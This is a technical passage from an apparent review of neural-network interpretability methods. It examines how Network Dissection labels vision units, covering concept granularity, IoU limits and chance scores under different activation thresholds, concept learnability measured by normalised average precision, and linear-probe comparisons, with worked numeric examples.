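Merging labels by shared synonyms leaves many closely related words separate. MIT CSAIL's *102/256 units covering 64 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, a results page for AlexNet's last convolutional layer, lists "building", "house" and "skyscraper" as separate concepts. Merging them would reduce the count from 64 to 62. *Knowledge-Aware Neuron Interpretation for Scene Classification* (Guan, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) criticises current methods for failing to merge concepts with equivalent meanings. But houses and skyscrapers look quite different, and a network could reasonably have a separate unit for each. The case for merging "cushion" and "pillow" is stronger.

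La Rosa and Gilpin estimated how often such words cause disagreement. They labelled the same 512 units twice with the same concept list, once using the human annotations of ADE20k and once using masks from a segmentation model. In the highest activation range, the two sets of labels shared only 56 per cent of their concepts. One unit, for example, was labelled "CD player" in one run and "video player" in the other.

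Differences affecting 12 per cent of concepts are attributed to granularity. WordNet could unify a third of these under a broader term. The rest were pairs such as "mountain" and "hill" that appeared together in more than three-quarters of the relevant images. WordNet could not unify "cushion" and "pillow", so an automatic merge would still need checking by hand. To see how much near-synonyms matter, an analyst can count the distinct labels before and after grouping them and report both numbers.

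### Labels for pixels and labels for whole images

Labels also differ in spatial grain. Broden labels objects and parts pixel by pixel, but a scene or texture label covers the whole image, so an IoU means something different for each kind of label. Suppose a unit responds to stoves, and ten kitchen photographs of 100 pixels each show a 10-pixel stove. The unit is on in 6 stove pixels per photograph and nowhere else. Across these photographs, its IoU is 0.6 with the stove label but 0.06 with the kitchen label.

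| Label | Labelled pixels | Overlap | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stove (object) | 100 | 60 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Kitchen (scene) | 1,000 | 60 | 1,000 | 0.06 |

If "stove" were missing from the list, the unit would be counted as a kitchen detector. A unit that was active on the same number of floor pixels in each kitchen would also score 0.06 for "kitchen". Scoring a unit against a whole-image label therefore tests whether it responds in the right images, but not whether it responds in the right place within them.

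A scene unit also has to cover much more of an image to reach a given score. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has eight scene units on MIT CSAIL's list. Seven score between 0.04 and 0.06, and the eighth, "mountain snowy", scores 0.14. Raising the pass mark to 0.07 would remove those seven, though their scores may be low because of how Broden labels scenes rather than because the units are poor.

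The code also allows several texture labels for one image, and each label covers every pixel, even if its texture occupies only a corner. For these reasons, a layer with 20 texture detectors and 10 object detectors is not necessarily better at textures than at objects. Comparing the same category across networks is safer. *CLIP-Dissect* avoids this difference between categories by ignoring where a unit responds, but this gives it some difficulty with low-level concepts.

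### How people judged the labels

Bau and colleagues checked their labels against human judgement, using an AlexNet trained on scenes. They started with people's short descriptions of each unit and kept the units whose descriptions other raters accepted. Raters then saw 15 images, with the regions that activated the unit most strongly highlighted, and answered yes or no to whether a phrase described most of those regions. Some phrases were human descriptions and others were Network Dissection labels, and raters did not know which were which. Zhou and colleagues later published the results by type of unit.

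| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units with an accepted human description | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Human descriptions judged descriptive | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Network Dissection labels judged descriptive | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |
| – for colour units | 44% | 53% | 55% | 42% | 67% |
| – for texture units | 26% | 58% | 42% | 54% | 39% |
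| – for object units | 0% | 59% | 57% | 65% | 75% |

The labels described units best at conv5, the last convolutional layer, and worst at conv1, the first. Bau and colleagues link the poor result at conv1 to Broden's vocabulary, whose colour and texture labels could describe only a minority of the units there well.

The results by type partly support this. Colour and texture units make up 55 of the 57 at conv1 but only 35 of the 194 at conv5. If conv5 had the same mix as conv1, its figure would be about 58 per cent instead of 71, so the difference in mix accounts for 13 of the 34 points between the two layers. The other 21 points come mainly from colour and texture labels fitting worse at conv1 than at conv5. Units in a first layer typically respond to edges and contrasts between colours, which eleven colour names and 47 texture names describe poorly. A missing or badly matched word can matter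 in later layers too. For example, people described one conv4 unit as "horizontal lines", but its Network Dissection label was "crosswalk".

The test leaves out the units that people could not describe. It is also lenient towards broad labels, since a rater who sees 15 terriers would presumably accept "dog". The 71 per cent is therefore better evidence that the labels are accurate than that they have the right grain.

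The test also suggests that the count leaves out units with good labels. Raters accepted about 138 labels at conv5, but MIT CSAIL lists only 102 passing units. If both figures describe the same network, at least 36 units had an acceptable label but scored below 0.04.

### The cost of a longer list

Adding labels can fill gaps in the concept list, but it also gives each unit more chances of a spurious best match. If the images and existing masks stay the same, a new label can raise a unit's best score but never lower it. The number of passing units therefore stays the same or grows, whether or not the new labels fit the units well.

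Suppose each wrong label has a 1 in 2,000 chance of matching a given unit by accident, independently of the others. With 100 labels, about 5 per cent of units would have at least one spurious match. With 1,197 labels, about 45 per cent would. Real labels overlap, so the chances are not independent and the numbers only illustrate how the risk grows. Adding labels can raise or lower the number of unique detectors. If a dog unit and a cat unit both fit a new label "animal" better than their old ones, two distinct labels become one.

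Most additions will probably match nothing. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) notes that only about a quarter of the concepts in Network Dissection's dataset match any unit, even in a ResNet, the architecture with the most unique detectors in the original comparisons. It is riskier to add a concept after looking at a unit's images, as La Rosa and Gilpin did with the shop unit. They argue that this is safe because the algorithm discards a suggested concept that fits worse than the existing ones. But a suggestion could still fit those particular images by chance, so the analyst should score the new label on images that were not used to choose it.

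## Checking whether the concepts can be learned

A network may be unable to recognise a concept even if the concept has enough images, a good name and the right level of specificity. Network Dissection still scores every unit against it. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend first checking how well a simple classifier can predict each concept from a network's features, which they call the concept's learnability.

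Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that a concept must be learnable to correctly explain a network's class prediction, though learnability alone is not enough. For example, explaining a prediction of "bedroom" by the bed in the picture assumes that the network detects the bed first and then uses it as evidence for the bedroom. If the network recognises bedrooms more easily than beds, it probably relies on something other than the bed. Unit labels rest on a related assumption. A unit can be a good bathtub detector only if the network extracts enough information to find bathtubs.

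### Normalised average precision

To compare a concept with a class, an analyst needs a score that does not depend on how common each of them is. The usual score, average precision, does depend on it. It starts from the classifier's ranking of the images, from most to least likely to contain the concept. At a cut-off $c$ in this ranking, let $R(c)$ be the share of the concept's images that the classifier flags, $F(c)$ the number of other images that it flags, and $N_j$ the number of images that contain concept $j$. The share of flagged images that really contain the concept is

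$$P(c) = \frac{R(c)\,N_j}{R(c)\,N_j + F(c)}$$

Average precision is the mean of $P(c)$ over the places in the ranking where the concept's images occur. (Some papers on unit labels use the word "precision" for $R(c)$ instead, so it is safer to go by the definitions.)

Because $N_j$ is in the formula, a common concept scores higher than a rare one even when the classifier separates both equally well. Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai (2012), in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors*, solved this by replacing $N_j$ with the same constant $N$ for every concept:

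$$P_N(c) = \frac{R(c)\,N}{R(c)\,N + F(c)}$$

The normalised average precision is the mean of $P_N(c)$. Ramaswamy and colleagues choose $N$ to match the base rate of the classes, which is one image in 365 for scenes and one in 200 for bird species. In the invented example below, each classifier finds half of its concept's images and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The example has 3,650 images and a base rate of 1/365, so $N$ is 10.

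| | Common concept | Rare concept |
|---|---|---|
| Images with the concept | 350 | 10 |
| Correctly flagged | 175 | 5 |
| Wrongly flagged | 33 | 36 |
| $P(c)$ | 84% | 12% |
| $P_N(c)$ | 13% | 12% |

Normalisation can change which class appears easier to detect. Hoiem and colleagues used a test set with 4,528 people and only 244 cows. For one of the detectors they tested, ordinary average precision was 0.410 for people and 0.214 for cows. After normalisation, the scores were 0.214 for people and 0.311 for cows.

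The fixed base rate is so low that even useful classifiers get low scores. Random guessing would score about 0.3 per cent at a base rate of 1/365 and 0.5 per cent at 1/200.

### Concepts and the classes they explain

Ramaswamy and colleagues passed the images through a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet and took the output of the last layer before the classifier. They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, for each concept with more than ten positive images. They refer to Broden concepts in the main text but report in the supplement that the images came only from ADE20k, so the test probably left out Broden's separate texture and material collections. The second dataset was CUB, which contains photographs of 200 bird species and covers 112 attributes such as bill colour. The class scores came from networks already trained to predict those classes.

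| Concepts and classes | Median concept | Median class |
|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts, Places365 scenes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| CUB attributes, CUB species | 2.3% | 65.9% |

A low median would matter less if explanations mostly used concepts that are easy to learn. To test this, Ramaswamy and colleagues took ten random scenes and explained each with Interpretable Basis Decomposition, a method that writes a class as a weighted sum of concept vectors plus a remainder. They compared each scene with its five most heavily weighted concepts. Four of the ten scenes are below, with normalised average precision in per cent.

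| Scene | Concepts with the largest weights |
|---|---|
| Bathroom (43.3) | toilet (39.9), shower (18.8), countertop (12.6), bathtub (11.1), screen door (9.6) |
| Kitchen (33.9) | work surface (24.8), stove (18.2), cabinet (10.3), refrigerator (8.8), doorframe (2.8) |
| Art gallery (27.4) | binder (42.6), drawing (10.8), painting (10.5), frame (2.5), sculpture (0.7) |
| Water park (38.3) | roller coaster (73.0), hot tub (59.1), playground (44.9), ride (38.0), swimming pool (36.7) |

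All five bathroom concepts are harder to learn than "bathroom". The score for toilets is close to the score for bathrooms, but the score for bathtubs is only about a quarter of it. This makes it hard to believe that the network recognises a bathroom by first finding the bathtub. The kitchen concepts are also all harder to learn than "kitchen". The other eight scenes each have at least one concept that is easier than the scene, and across all ten scenes this is true of 14 of the 50 concepts. But some of these easier concepts are not sensible explanations. The only one for "art gallery" is "binder", and the only one for an indoor store is "shanties".

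The premise that a concept must be easier than its class is also too strict, because a network can combine several weak clues. Suppose five detectors, one for each bathroom concept, each respond to half of all bathrooms and to 1 per cent of other rooms. If 1 in 365 rooms is a bathroom, only 12 per cent of the rooms that each detector flags are bathrooms. If the network classifies a room as a bathroom when at least two detectors respond, and their errors are independent, it finds 81 per cent of bathrooms and flags 0.1 per cent of other rooms. About 70 per cent of the rooms it flags are then bathrooms. The class is much easier than any of its concepts, even though the network uses only those concepts, although the gain would be smaller in practice because real errors are not independent. A concept that is harder than its class is therefore a reason to doubt the explanation, but it doesn't prove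 the explanation wrong.

### Whether the comparison is fair

The two sides of the comparison also had very different advantages. Most of the objections below are inferences from the study's design, and Ramaswamy and colleagues did not measure their effects.

All the scene network's layers were trained to tell scenes apart, using thousands of images per scene, whereas only a final linear layer was trained for the concept classifiers, sometimes with little more than ten positive images. If Ramaswamy and colleagues used the same split as in their other experiments (60 per cent for training, 20 for validation and 20 for testing), the classifiers for the rarest concepts had six or seven positive images for training and about two for testing.

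Fong and Vedaldi provide direct evidence that having so few examples makes concepts harder to learn. They compared classifiers that use all the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with classifiers that use only one. The full classifier should do at least as well, since it can ignore the other units, but it did worse for 133 Broden concepts. Of these, 103 had at most 20 positive training images, and all but one of the 133 had fewer than 100. The full classifiers had overfitted, learning accidental features of the few images available.

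Whole-image features put small objects at a further disadvantage. A ResNet18 averages each unit's map over 49 positions before its classifier, so an object that fills one position contributes only 2 per cent of the average. A bathroom usually fills the picture. Hoiem and colleagues found that an object's size was the best single predictor of how well the detectors of 2012 performed, although those detectors worked quite differently. Size cannot explain all of the low scores, since "field" scores just 6.8 per cent and fields tend to be large.

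Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether ImageNet was the wrong source of features. Using features from a network trained on Places365 instead made no significant difference. This check doesn't rule out the averaging or the shortage of examples as explanations, because both would affect either network.

A linear classifier might also miss concepts that the network encodes nonlinearly. *PoolBench* (2026) tested this on three language models, using both linear classifiers and small neural networks. The same concepts were hard for both, with scores near chance. If vision models behave similarly, the classifier's linearity is probably not the main problem.

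The bird comparison is even more lopsided. The species scores come from a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts the attributes and then predicts the species from them, while the median of 2.3 per cent comes from separate linear classifiers on ImageNet features. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the 112 attributes directly, and it got 96.5 per cent of the labels right.

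Part of the difference between 2.3 and 96.5 comes from using different scores. Suppose an attribute is present in 20 per cent of images, and a classifier finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. Its accuracy is 96.4 per cent, but at a base rate of 1/200 its $P_N$ is 22 per cent. The same base rate applies to the species, but a network that must choose one of 200 species will produce few false alarms for each.

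A fairer test would train the scene and concept classifiers in the same way. ADE20k has scene labels, so an analyst could fit a linear classifier for "bathroom" on the same features, with as many positive images as for "bathtub". If "bathroom" still scored much higher, the argument would be considerably stronger. Some gap seems likely to remain, given the size of the differences, but the published medians probably exaggerate it.

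### Why a hard concept may have few detectors

Differences in how hard concepts are to detect confound a count of units. If a layer has ten dog units and no bathtub units, bathtubs may not be useful to the network, or they may be hard to detect with these images and labels. They may be too small or too rare in the probe dataset, which is a separate problem from the limit that a concept's area places on its IoU.

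The labels may also be poor. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (2016) reports that the dataset's annotator labelled 61 images again after six months, and only 82.4 per cent of the pixels got the same label. Another 6.0 per cent got a different name (one region was "snow" in one round and "ground" in the other), and 5.9 per cent had a label in only one round. Agreement between different people is probably lower than this expert's agreement with their own earlier labels. On another 20 images, two outside annotators marked an average of 16 segments per image, compared with the expert's 29.

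Missing labels lower a unit's score directly. Suppose lamps cover 100 pixels and a unit is active in 50 of them and in 50 other pixels. Its IoU is 50/150 = 0.33. If the annotator missed half the lamp pixels, and the unit responds equally to both halves, the overlap falls to 25 pixels and the IoU to 25/125 = 0.20.

The same rate of labelling error can reduce accuracy far more for some concepts than for others. Park and colleagues randomly reversed a share of the attribute labels in CUB before training. With 20 per cent of labels reversed, accuracy fell to 66 per cent for the most vulnerable attributes, about a quarter of the total, but stayed at 99 per cent for the rest. They suspect that some attributes are vulnerable because their meanings are ambiguous, and that rare ones are vulnerable because wrong positive labels outnumber right ones. If a concept is present in 5 per cent of images and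 20 per cent of labels are reversed, only 17 per cent of the images labelled as positive contain it, compared with 80 per cent for a concept present in half of the images. ADE20k's errors are probably less harmful, since annotators miss objects more often than they label objects that aren't there.

Whether a concept can be learned also depends on the training method. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a training objective that often preserved concept scores better than the standard one when 10 to 40 per cent of labels were wrong. A low score may therefore be due as much to the classifier as to the features.

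People also have trouble recognising the labelled concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed 100 online participants photographs with a list of concepts and asked which ones were present. Participants recognised 71.7 per cent of the concepts that annotators had labelled in an image when the list had 8 entries, 61.0 per cent when it had 16 and 56.8 per cent when it had 32. Haste may explain some of the decline, since the median time per concept fell from 2.2 to 1.4 seconds.

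### Units that respond to an easier concept

Difficulty can also produce a mislabelled detector, because a network can use an easy concept as a substitute for a hard one that usually appears with it. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, showed this with computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. In one training set, a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball with flat faces) always appeared together. When tested on images in which the two appeared independently, the network was right about the torus 99.5 per cent of the time but about the icosphere only 43.1 per cent of the time, because it had learned to detect the torus and used it to predict the icosphere.

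The network does not always fail so completely on the harder concept. When cubes and spheres always appeared together, accuracy fell for both, to 66 and 78 per cent. With less training data, a weaker correlation was enough to cause the problem. The problem did not show up on a test set with the same correlation. Heidemann and colleagues also edited the bills out of some CUB photographs, and a network trained on CUB still confidently predicted attributes of the missing bills. The 96.5 per cent accuracy on CUB attributes may therefore come partly from the network using other parts of the bird.

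Pixel labels can help Network Dissection distinguish between concepts that often appear together. A unit that responds to toilets will not overlap with bathtubs, even if the two are often in the same room. Pixel labels don't help when a unit responds to a different property of the same pixels. For example, a unit that responds to white glazed surfaces would overlap with both toilets and bathtubs, and could receive either label. They also don't help with scenes and textures, whose labels cover the whole image.

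The classifiers used to measure learnability have the same weakness. *Probing the Probes* describes a test on 148 Broden objects with a ResNet50. For each object, the researchers trained an ordinary linear classifier and collected 50 images that it wrongly flagged. They then trained a second classifier to recognise those images, without using any image labelled as containing the object. On a balanced test, where guessing scores 50 per cent, the ordinary classifiers averaged 81 per cent and the second ones 74, so the second ones kept about three-quarters of the advantage over guessing. A classifier for "car" appeared to respond to roads and vegetation, and one for "building" to the upper corners of the image, perhaps as a sign of open sky.

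Some of those false alarms may have been images in which an annotator overlooked a horse in the background. Such images would count as horse-free, and the second classifier could have learned from the horses in them. These missed labels could explain part of the 74 per cent, but the roads and skies suggest that context explains a good deal of it.

A high learnability score therefore does not show that a network has learned the concept itself or that it uses the concept. *ICON decomposition* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which classifiers recovered concepts with high accuracy from networks whose task did not involve those concepts.

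### Dropping the hard concepts

Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest using only concepts that are easier to learn than the classes they explain. This is difficult to apply to unit counts, because a unit in the middle of a network does not belong to any one class. The analyst would have to choose a fixed minimum score instead. Setting the minimum at the median scene score of 37.5 per cent would remove well over half of the concepts, including every concept in the bathroom example except the toilet.

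A shorter list reduces the risk of accidental matches, but small and rare things would disappear from it first, whether or not the network represents them. Which concepts pass the minimum also depends on which network's features the analyst uses to measure learnability. If the features come from a scene network, the list will tend to keep the concepts that scene networks encode well, and a comparison with an object network will be biased.

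Another option is to take the concepts from the network itself. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) does this for concept bottleneck models and finds that the resulting concepts are easier to predict. But a list of concepts chosen this way cannot show what a network has failed to learn, and the list would be different for each network.

### Comparing a unit with the best linear probe

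A gentler correction keeps the hard concepts and adjusts for their difficulty. The analyst trains a linear probe, which is a classifier that combines all the units in the layer, and divides the unit's score by the probe's:

$$\text{relative score} = \frac{\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{unit}}}{\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{probe}}}$$

Fong and Vedaldi propose this ratio to measure how much a single unit contributes to a concept. Their probe gives each unit a weight, adds up the weights of the units that are on at each position, and predicts the concept wherever the sum is positive. A single unit is the special case in which every other weight is zero. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) also counts a linear combination of neurons as a unit, so the same measure can score single neurons and combinations.

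In these invented examples, only the lamp unit would pass the usual mark of 0.04.

| Concept | Unit's IoU | Probe's IoU | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.25 |
| Shower | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.75 |
| Doorframe | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.80 |

The shower unit does three-quarters as well as the probe on the whole layer, so its low IoU mostly reflects how hard showers are to detect. The lamp unit easily passes the threshold but does only a quarter as well as the probe. An advantage of the ratio is that label errors partly cancel out, because they lower both the unit's score and the probe's. The doorframe unit shows the main drawback. It has the highest ratio, but neither it nor the probe can detect doorframes, so the analyst still needs to set a minimum score for the probe.

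The probe's score is also not a true upper limit. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the probe matched or beat the best single unit for only 75.7 per cent of the concepts with pixel masks. For the rest, the best unit's relative score would be above 1. Most of these concepts had few training images or covered less than 1 per cent of the picture, so the correction is least reliable for rare or small concepts, which need it most.

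A probe that relies on context also sets the wrong standard. If the probe detects cars partly from the road beside them, a unit that responds only to cars may look worse than it is. Training the probe on pixel masks, as Fong and Vedaldi do, should reduce the problem. In *Probing the Probes*, classifiers trained on masks responded more to the car's shiny metal and less to its surroundings.

Dividing a unit's score by the probe's score measures how concentrated a concept is in that unit, rather than how well the unit detects it. Fong and Vedaldi found that combining units improved average scores two- to fourfold in networks trained with human labels, but five- to sixfold in self-supervised ones. Self-supervised networks thus seem to spread Broden's concepts over more units, and a count of single-unit detectors understates what their layers contain. The relative score would not correct this,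 because it is low whenever a concept is spread out. It can also be high for a network that barely represents a concept, if one unit holds the little information there is. When comparing networks, an analyst should therefore report the probe's own score next to the relative score.

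## Setting the activation threshold

The analyst also has to choose τ, the share of a unit's activations that count as "on". Raising τ above the default of 0.005 lowers the unit's cut-off $T_k$, so the mask grows to include weaker responses. These may come from different things in the images, which can change the label. But a larger mask also changes the IoU of every concept, so the best match can change even if the weaker responses come from the same things.

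### The highest possible score

Let $p$ be the share of pixels that a concept covers, τ the share in which the unit is on, and $o$ the share in which both are present. Then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{o}{\tau + p - o}$$

This grows with $o$, which is largest when the smaller region lies entirely inside the larger one. The overlap then equals the smaller area and the union equals the larger, which gives the limit used earlier for dogs in Pascal and ADE20k:

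$$\mathrm{IoU} \leq \frac{\min(\tau, p)}{\max(\tau, p)}$$

For a pass mark $m$, a concept can pass only if $p$ lies between $m\tau$ and $\tau/m$. At the default settings, this range is 0.02 to 12.5 per cent.

The limit equals 1 only when $p$ = τ, so the choice of τ also determines what size of concept can score best. At the default setting, this is a concept that covers 0.5 per cent of the pixels.

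### The score expected by chance

Now suppose that the unit's region has nothing to do with the concept. The concept then covers the same share of the unit's region as of the whole dataset, so $o = \tau p$ and the expected score is about

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{chance}} = \frac{\tau p}{\tau + p - \tau p}$$

The table compares a concept that covers 1 per cent of the pixels with one that covers 30 per cent.

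| τ | Concepts that can exceed 0.04 | Highest IoU, p = 1% | Highest IoU, p = 30% | Chance IoU, p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.01% to 6.25% of pixels | 0.25 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| 0.005 | 0.02% to 12.5% | 0.50 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.04% to 25% | 1.00 | 0.033 | 0.010 |
| 0.02 | 0.08% to 50% | 0.50 | 0.067 | 0.019 |
| 0.04 | 0.16% and above | 0.25 | 0.133 | 0.037 |
| 0.1 | 0.4% and above | 0.10 | 0.333 | 0.081 |

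At τ = 0.1, the common concept reaches twice the required score by chance. Any concept that covers more than 6.25 per cent of the pixels would also pass by chance. Broden's eleven colours cover an average of 9.1 per cent each, so almost any unit could be labelled a detector of some colour.

The chance score, which is the expected score of an unrelated concept, cannot exceed τ, however common the concept is. With a pass mark of 0.04, a τ of 0.04 or less therefore keeps the chance score from passing. At the default τ, the chance score is at most an eighth of the pass mark.

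Colours still become much easier to match well before τ reaches 0.1. At τ = 0.005, a unit passes for an average colour only if about 74 per cent of its region lies inside that colour. At τ = 0.04, it needs only 13 per cent, little more than the 9 per cent expected by chance.

### Why both results are approximate

Both formulas use τ, which applies to all the images, although the IoU is computed on only a subset. A unit that responds mainly to texture photographs might be active in only 0.2 per cent of the area used to score objects. Only objects that cover between 0.008 and 5 per cent of that area could then pass. An analyst can avoid this error by replacing τ with the share of the area in which each unit is active, measured on the images that enter the IoU sum.

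Enlarging the maps adds a further discrepancy, because the region above $T_k$ around a cell in the enlarged map may be smaller or larger than the cell, depending on how far the cell's value exceeds $T_k$.

The chance formula also assumes that the two regions are independent. Floors lie near the bottom of most photographs, so a unit that was always active there would match "floor" better than the formula predicts, even if it did not respond to floors. Individual scores would also vary around the expected value. An analyst therefore needs an empirical baseline to estimate how many units pass by chance.

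### The sweep from 0.0025 to 0.04

Zhou and colleagues tested a range of thresholds on the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. They found fewer object detectors at thresholds below 0.005. As they raised τ towards 0.04, more units received general labels such as colours and textures. For example, one unit responded to paintings and another to horses, but at loose thresholds the best label for both was "brown".

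The limits above predict much of this pattern. Halving τ to 0.0025 halves the highest possible score for any concept that covers more than 0.5 per cent of the pixels, so some larger objects no longer pass. Raising τ increases the highest possible score for colours and lowers it for most objects.

A unit's label can change from "horse" to "brown". Suppose, for example, that horses cover 0.4 per cent of the pixels and brown covers 15 per cent.

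| τ | Horse pixels found | Share of unit's region that is brown | IoU for "horse" | IoU for "brown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 37.5% | 60% | 0.200 | 0.020 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 55% | 0.167 | 0.036 |
| 0.02 | 62.5% | 50% | 0.116 | 0.063 |
| 0.04 | 75% | 40% | 0.073 | 0.092 |

As τ increases, the unit's region covers more of the horses, and a smaller share of the region is brown. Even so, the unit's label changes from "horse" to "brown", because enlarging the region lowers the score for a small concept like "horse" and raises it for a large one like "brown".

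The change also affects the number of units that pass and the number of unique detectors differently. A painting unit and a horse unit contribute two unique detectors at τ = 0.005, but only one once both are labelled "brown". If every unit in a layer of 256 received a colour label, all 256 might pass, but the layer would have at most eleven unique detectors.

### Whether a tight threshold is justified

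Zhou and colleagues defend the tight threshold by arguing that it reveals which specific concepts a unit responds to. In their view, the painting and horse units are both generally sensitive to brown, and a loose threshold hides what distinguishes them.

The example partly supports this. For "brown" to overtake "horse" at τ = 0.04, about a third of the unit's region has to be brown, which is roughly twice the share expected by chance. The real units probably had some preference for brown. But they had the same preference at the tight threshold, where "brown" could not have scored above 0.033 in the example even if the unit's whole region had been brown. The absence of colour labels at τ = 0.005 is therefore weak evidence that units do not respond to colours.

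If a label is meant to name what activates a unit most, a tight threshold is still the better choice. Horses cover a small part of the images, so a unit that responds to them often enough to reach an IoU of 0.2 must be selecting something close to horses. Many unrelated units could reach an IoU of 0.09 for "brown".

However, this is not a reason to choose 0.005 over, say, 0.003 or 0.01. If raising τ and lowering it both make object labels rarer, the default nearly maximises the layer's count of object detectors. The published sweep also covers only one layer of one network. A network whose units respond to larger things might gain detectors at τ = 0.01 while another loses them, so a ranking of networks at the default may not hold at other values.

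*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) describes a labelling method that is much less sensitive to its threshold. The method starts from a unit's highest activations and drops those that are too low relative to the unit's median. As the required ratio rose from 4 to 12 on a ResNet-50, one measure of how similar the final-layer labels were to the reference names stayed between 0.78 and 0.80. But the images that mattered most passed the filter at every setting, so this is a milder test than the AlexNet sweep, which increased the active area sixteenfold.

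### Labels for weaker activations

A threshold that keeps only the top 0.5 per cent of each unit's activations leaves the rest unexamined. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) argue that labels based on the rest give a fuller picture. They still choose the best match by IoU, but their labels can combine up to three concepts with "and", "or" and "not".

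They first increased the active share in steps from 0.5 to 50 per cent for 100 units. Colours became more common among the labels and objects less common. La Rosa (2024) returns to the experiment in a doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, and adds that scene labels also became rarer. The drop in scene labels would be expected from the limit on IoU. An average Broden scene has 38 images, or about 0.2 per cent of the roughly 20,000 in ADE. A unit that matched such a scene perfectly could score at most 0.38 at τ = 0.005 and 0.01 at τ = 0.2.

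La Rosa and colleagues doubt that mask size explains the change. They argue that a larger mask should help small concepts more than large ones, and that colours and objects have similar average areas but change in opposite directions. The first argument fails once τ exceeds $p$, because a larger mask then lowers the highest possible score. In the second, they seem to overlook how often the concepts occur. IoU depends on a concept's area across the whole dataset, and colours occur in far more of Broden's images than objects do.

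A second comparison gives better evidence. They took ranges of the same size, starting from the weakest non-zero activations instead of the strongest, and got a different mix of labels. Mask size cannot explain this difference. But the difference does not show that the weak activations pick out concepts of their own, because they could also be close to random.

To label the ranges separately, La Rosa and colleagues collected each unit's non-zero activations over the whole dataset and sorted them into five groups with k-means, which groups similar values. Each group's lowest and highest values set a range, and a pixel counted as on only if its activation fell within that range. They preferred this to equal percentiles because a percentile boundary might split the responses to one concept between two ranges. When they used ten or fifteen groups instead of five, most labels were repeats.

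The table gives their results for a ResNet18 and, in one column, a DenseNet161, both trained on scenes and probed with ADE20k. "Default labels" are combinations of colours, or of colours and very general concepts, such as "black or blue or sky". The same few labels recur across many units and also appear in untrained networks.

| Range of activations | Mean IoU, ResNet18 | Default labels, ResNet18 | Default labels, DenseNet161 |
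|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 95% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 30% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% | 5% |

The lowest range in the ResNet18 has the highest IoU, 0.27, and the least informative labels. On average, 54 per cent of the active region lies inside the labelled region, and 34 per cent of the labelled region is active. The same figures would result, with an IoU of 0.26, if the two regions were unrelated and the labelled region covered 54 per cent of the pixels and the active region 34 per cent. Three common colours could plausibly cover about half of the pixels, so the range's IoU may be almost entirely due to chance. An analyst who compared ranges by IoU alone would conclude that the weakest activations were the easiest to interpret.

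In the DenseNet161, the default labels are concentrated in the middle range instead. The layer has no ReLU, which would replace negative values with zero, so its lowest range contains strongly negative activations and its middle range contains those near zero. Most of the strongly negative ranges have specific labels. Network Dissection would miss the concepts associated with these activations at any reasonable τ because it counts only the highest activations.

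La Rosa and colleagues also report that, in networks with ReLU, labels become more specific as activations increase. Unit 455, for example, responds to streets in increasingly specific contexts. Low activation ranges tend to receive labels such as "building" or "sky", and the regions they cover often surround the object that produces the strongest response. Enlarging the activation maps may partly explain this. A strong response to an aeroplane fades gradually into its surroundings, so the intermediate values form a ring that lies largely on sky. The unit could get the label "sky" for that range without responding to sky.

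Other units have unrelated labels in different ranges. Unit 368, for example, matches windmills, closets and amusement parks. The researchers inspected 128 units by hand and judged that about 85 per cent had unrelated labels across the five ranges. An earlier study that considered only the highest activations found unrelated labels for 31 per cent of units. The researchers warn that these judgements are subjective. The 85 per cent figure may also overestimate the share of polysemantic units, because a default label in the lowest range has little to do with any object in the highest.

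### Whether the weaker activations matter

Weak activations could be safe to ignore if the network did not use them. La Rosa and colleagues tested whether it does by masking the activations in one range at a time and counting how many predictions changed.

| Activations masked | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| Range 1 (lowest) | 9.7% |
| Range 2 | 12.9% |
| Range 3 | 12.3% |
| Range 4 | 11.6% |
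| Range 5 (highest) | 13.8% |
| Top 0.5 per cent only | 12.9% |

They conclude that activations across the full range affect the network's decisions. Even the lowest range, whose labels are uninformative, changes almost a tenth of the predictions.

However, the ranges contain very different numbers of activations. If the test used the ResNet18, the last layer has 512 maps of 49 cells, or 25,088 values per image, and the top 0.5 per cent is about 125 values. Masking these changes nearly as many predictions as masking all of range 5, which contains them. Each strong activation therefore matters far more than each weak one, and the weak ones matter mainly because there are so many. Masking equal numbers of activations from each range would have separated the effect of strength from the effect of number.

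Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, reached a similar result with a different method. They set each unit of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how much this changed the accuracy and loss (a measure of the network's error) on every ImageNet validation image. They then ranked the images by how strongly each one activated the unit and added up the sizes of the changes, whether helpful or harmful.

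| Images that activate the unit most | Share of the unit's total effect, all layers | Share in the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
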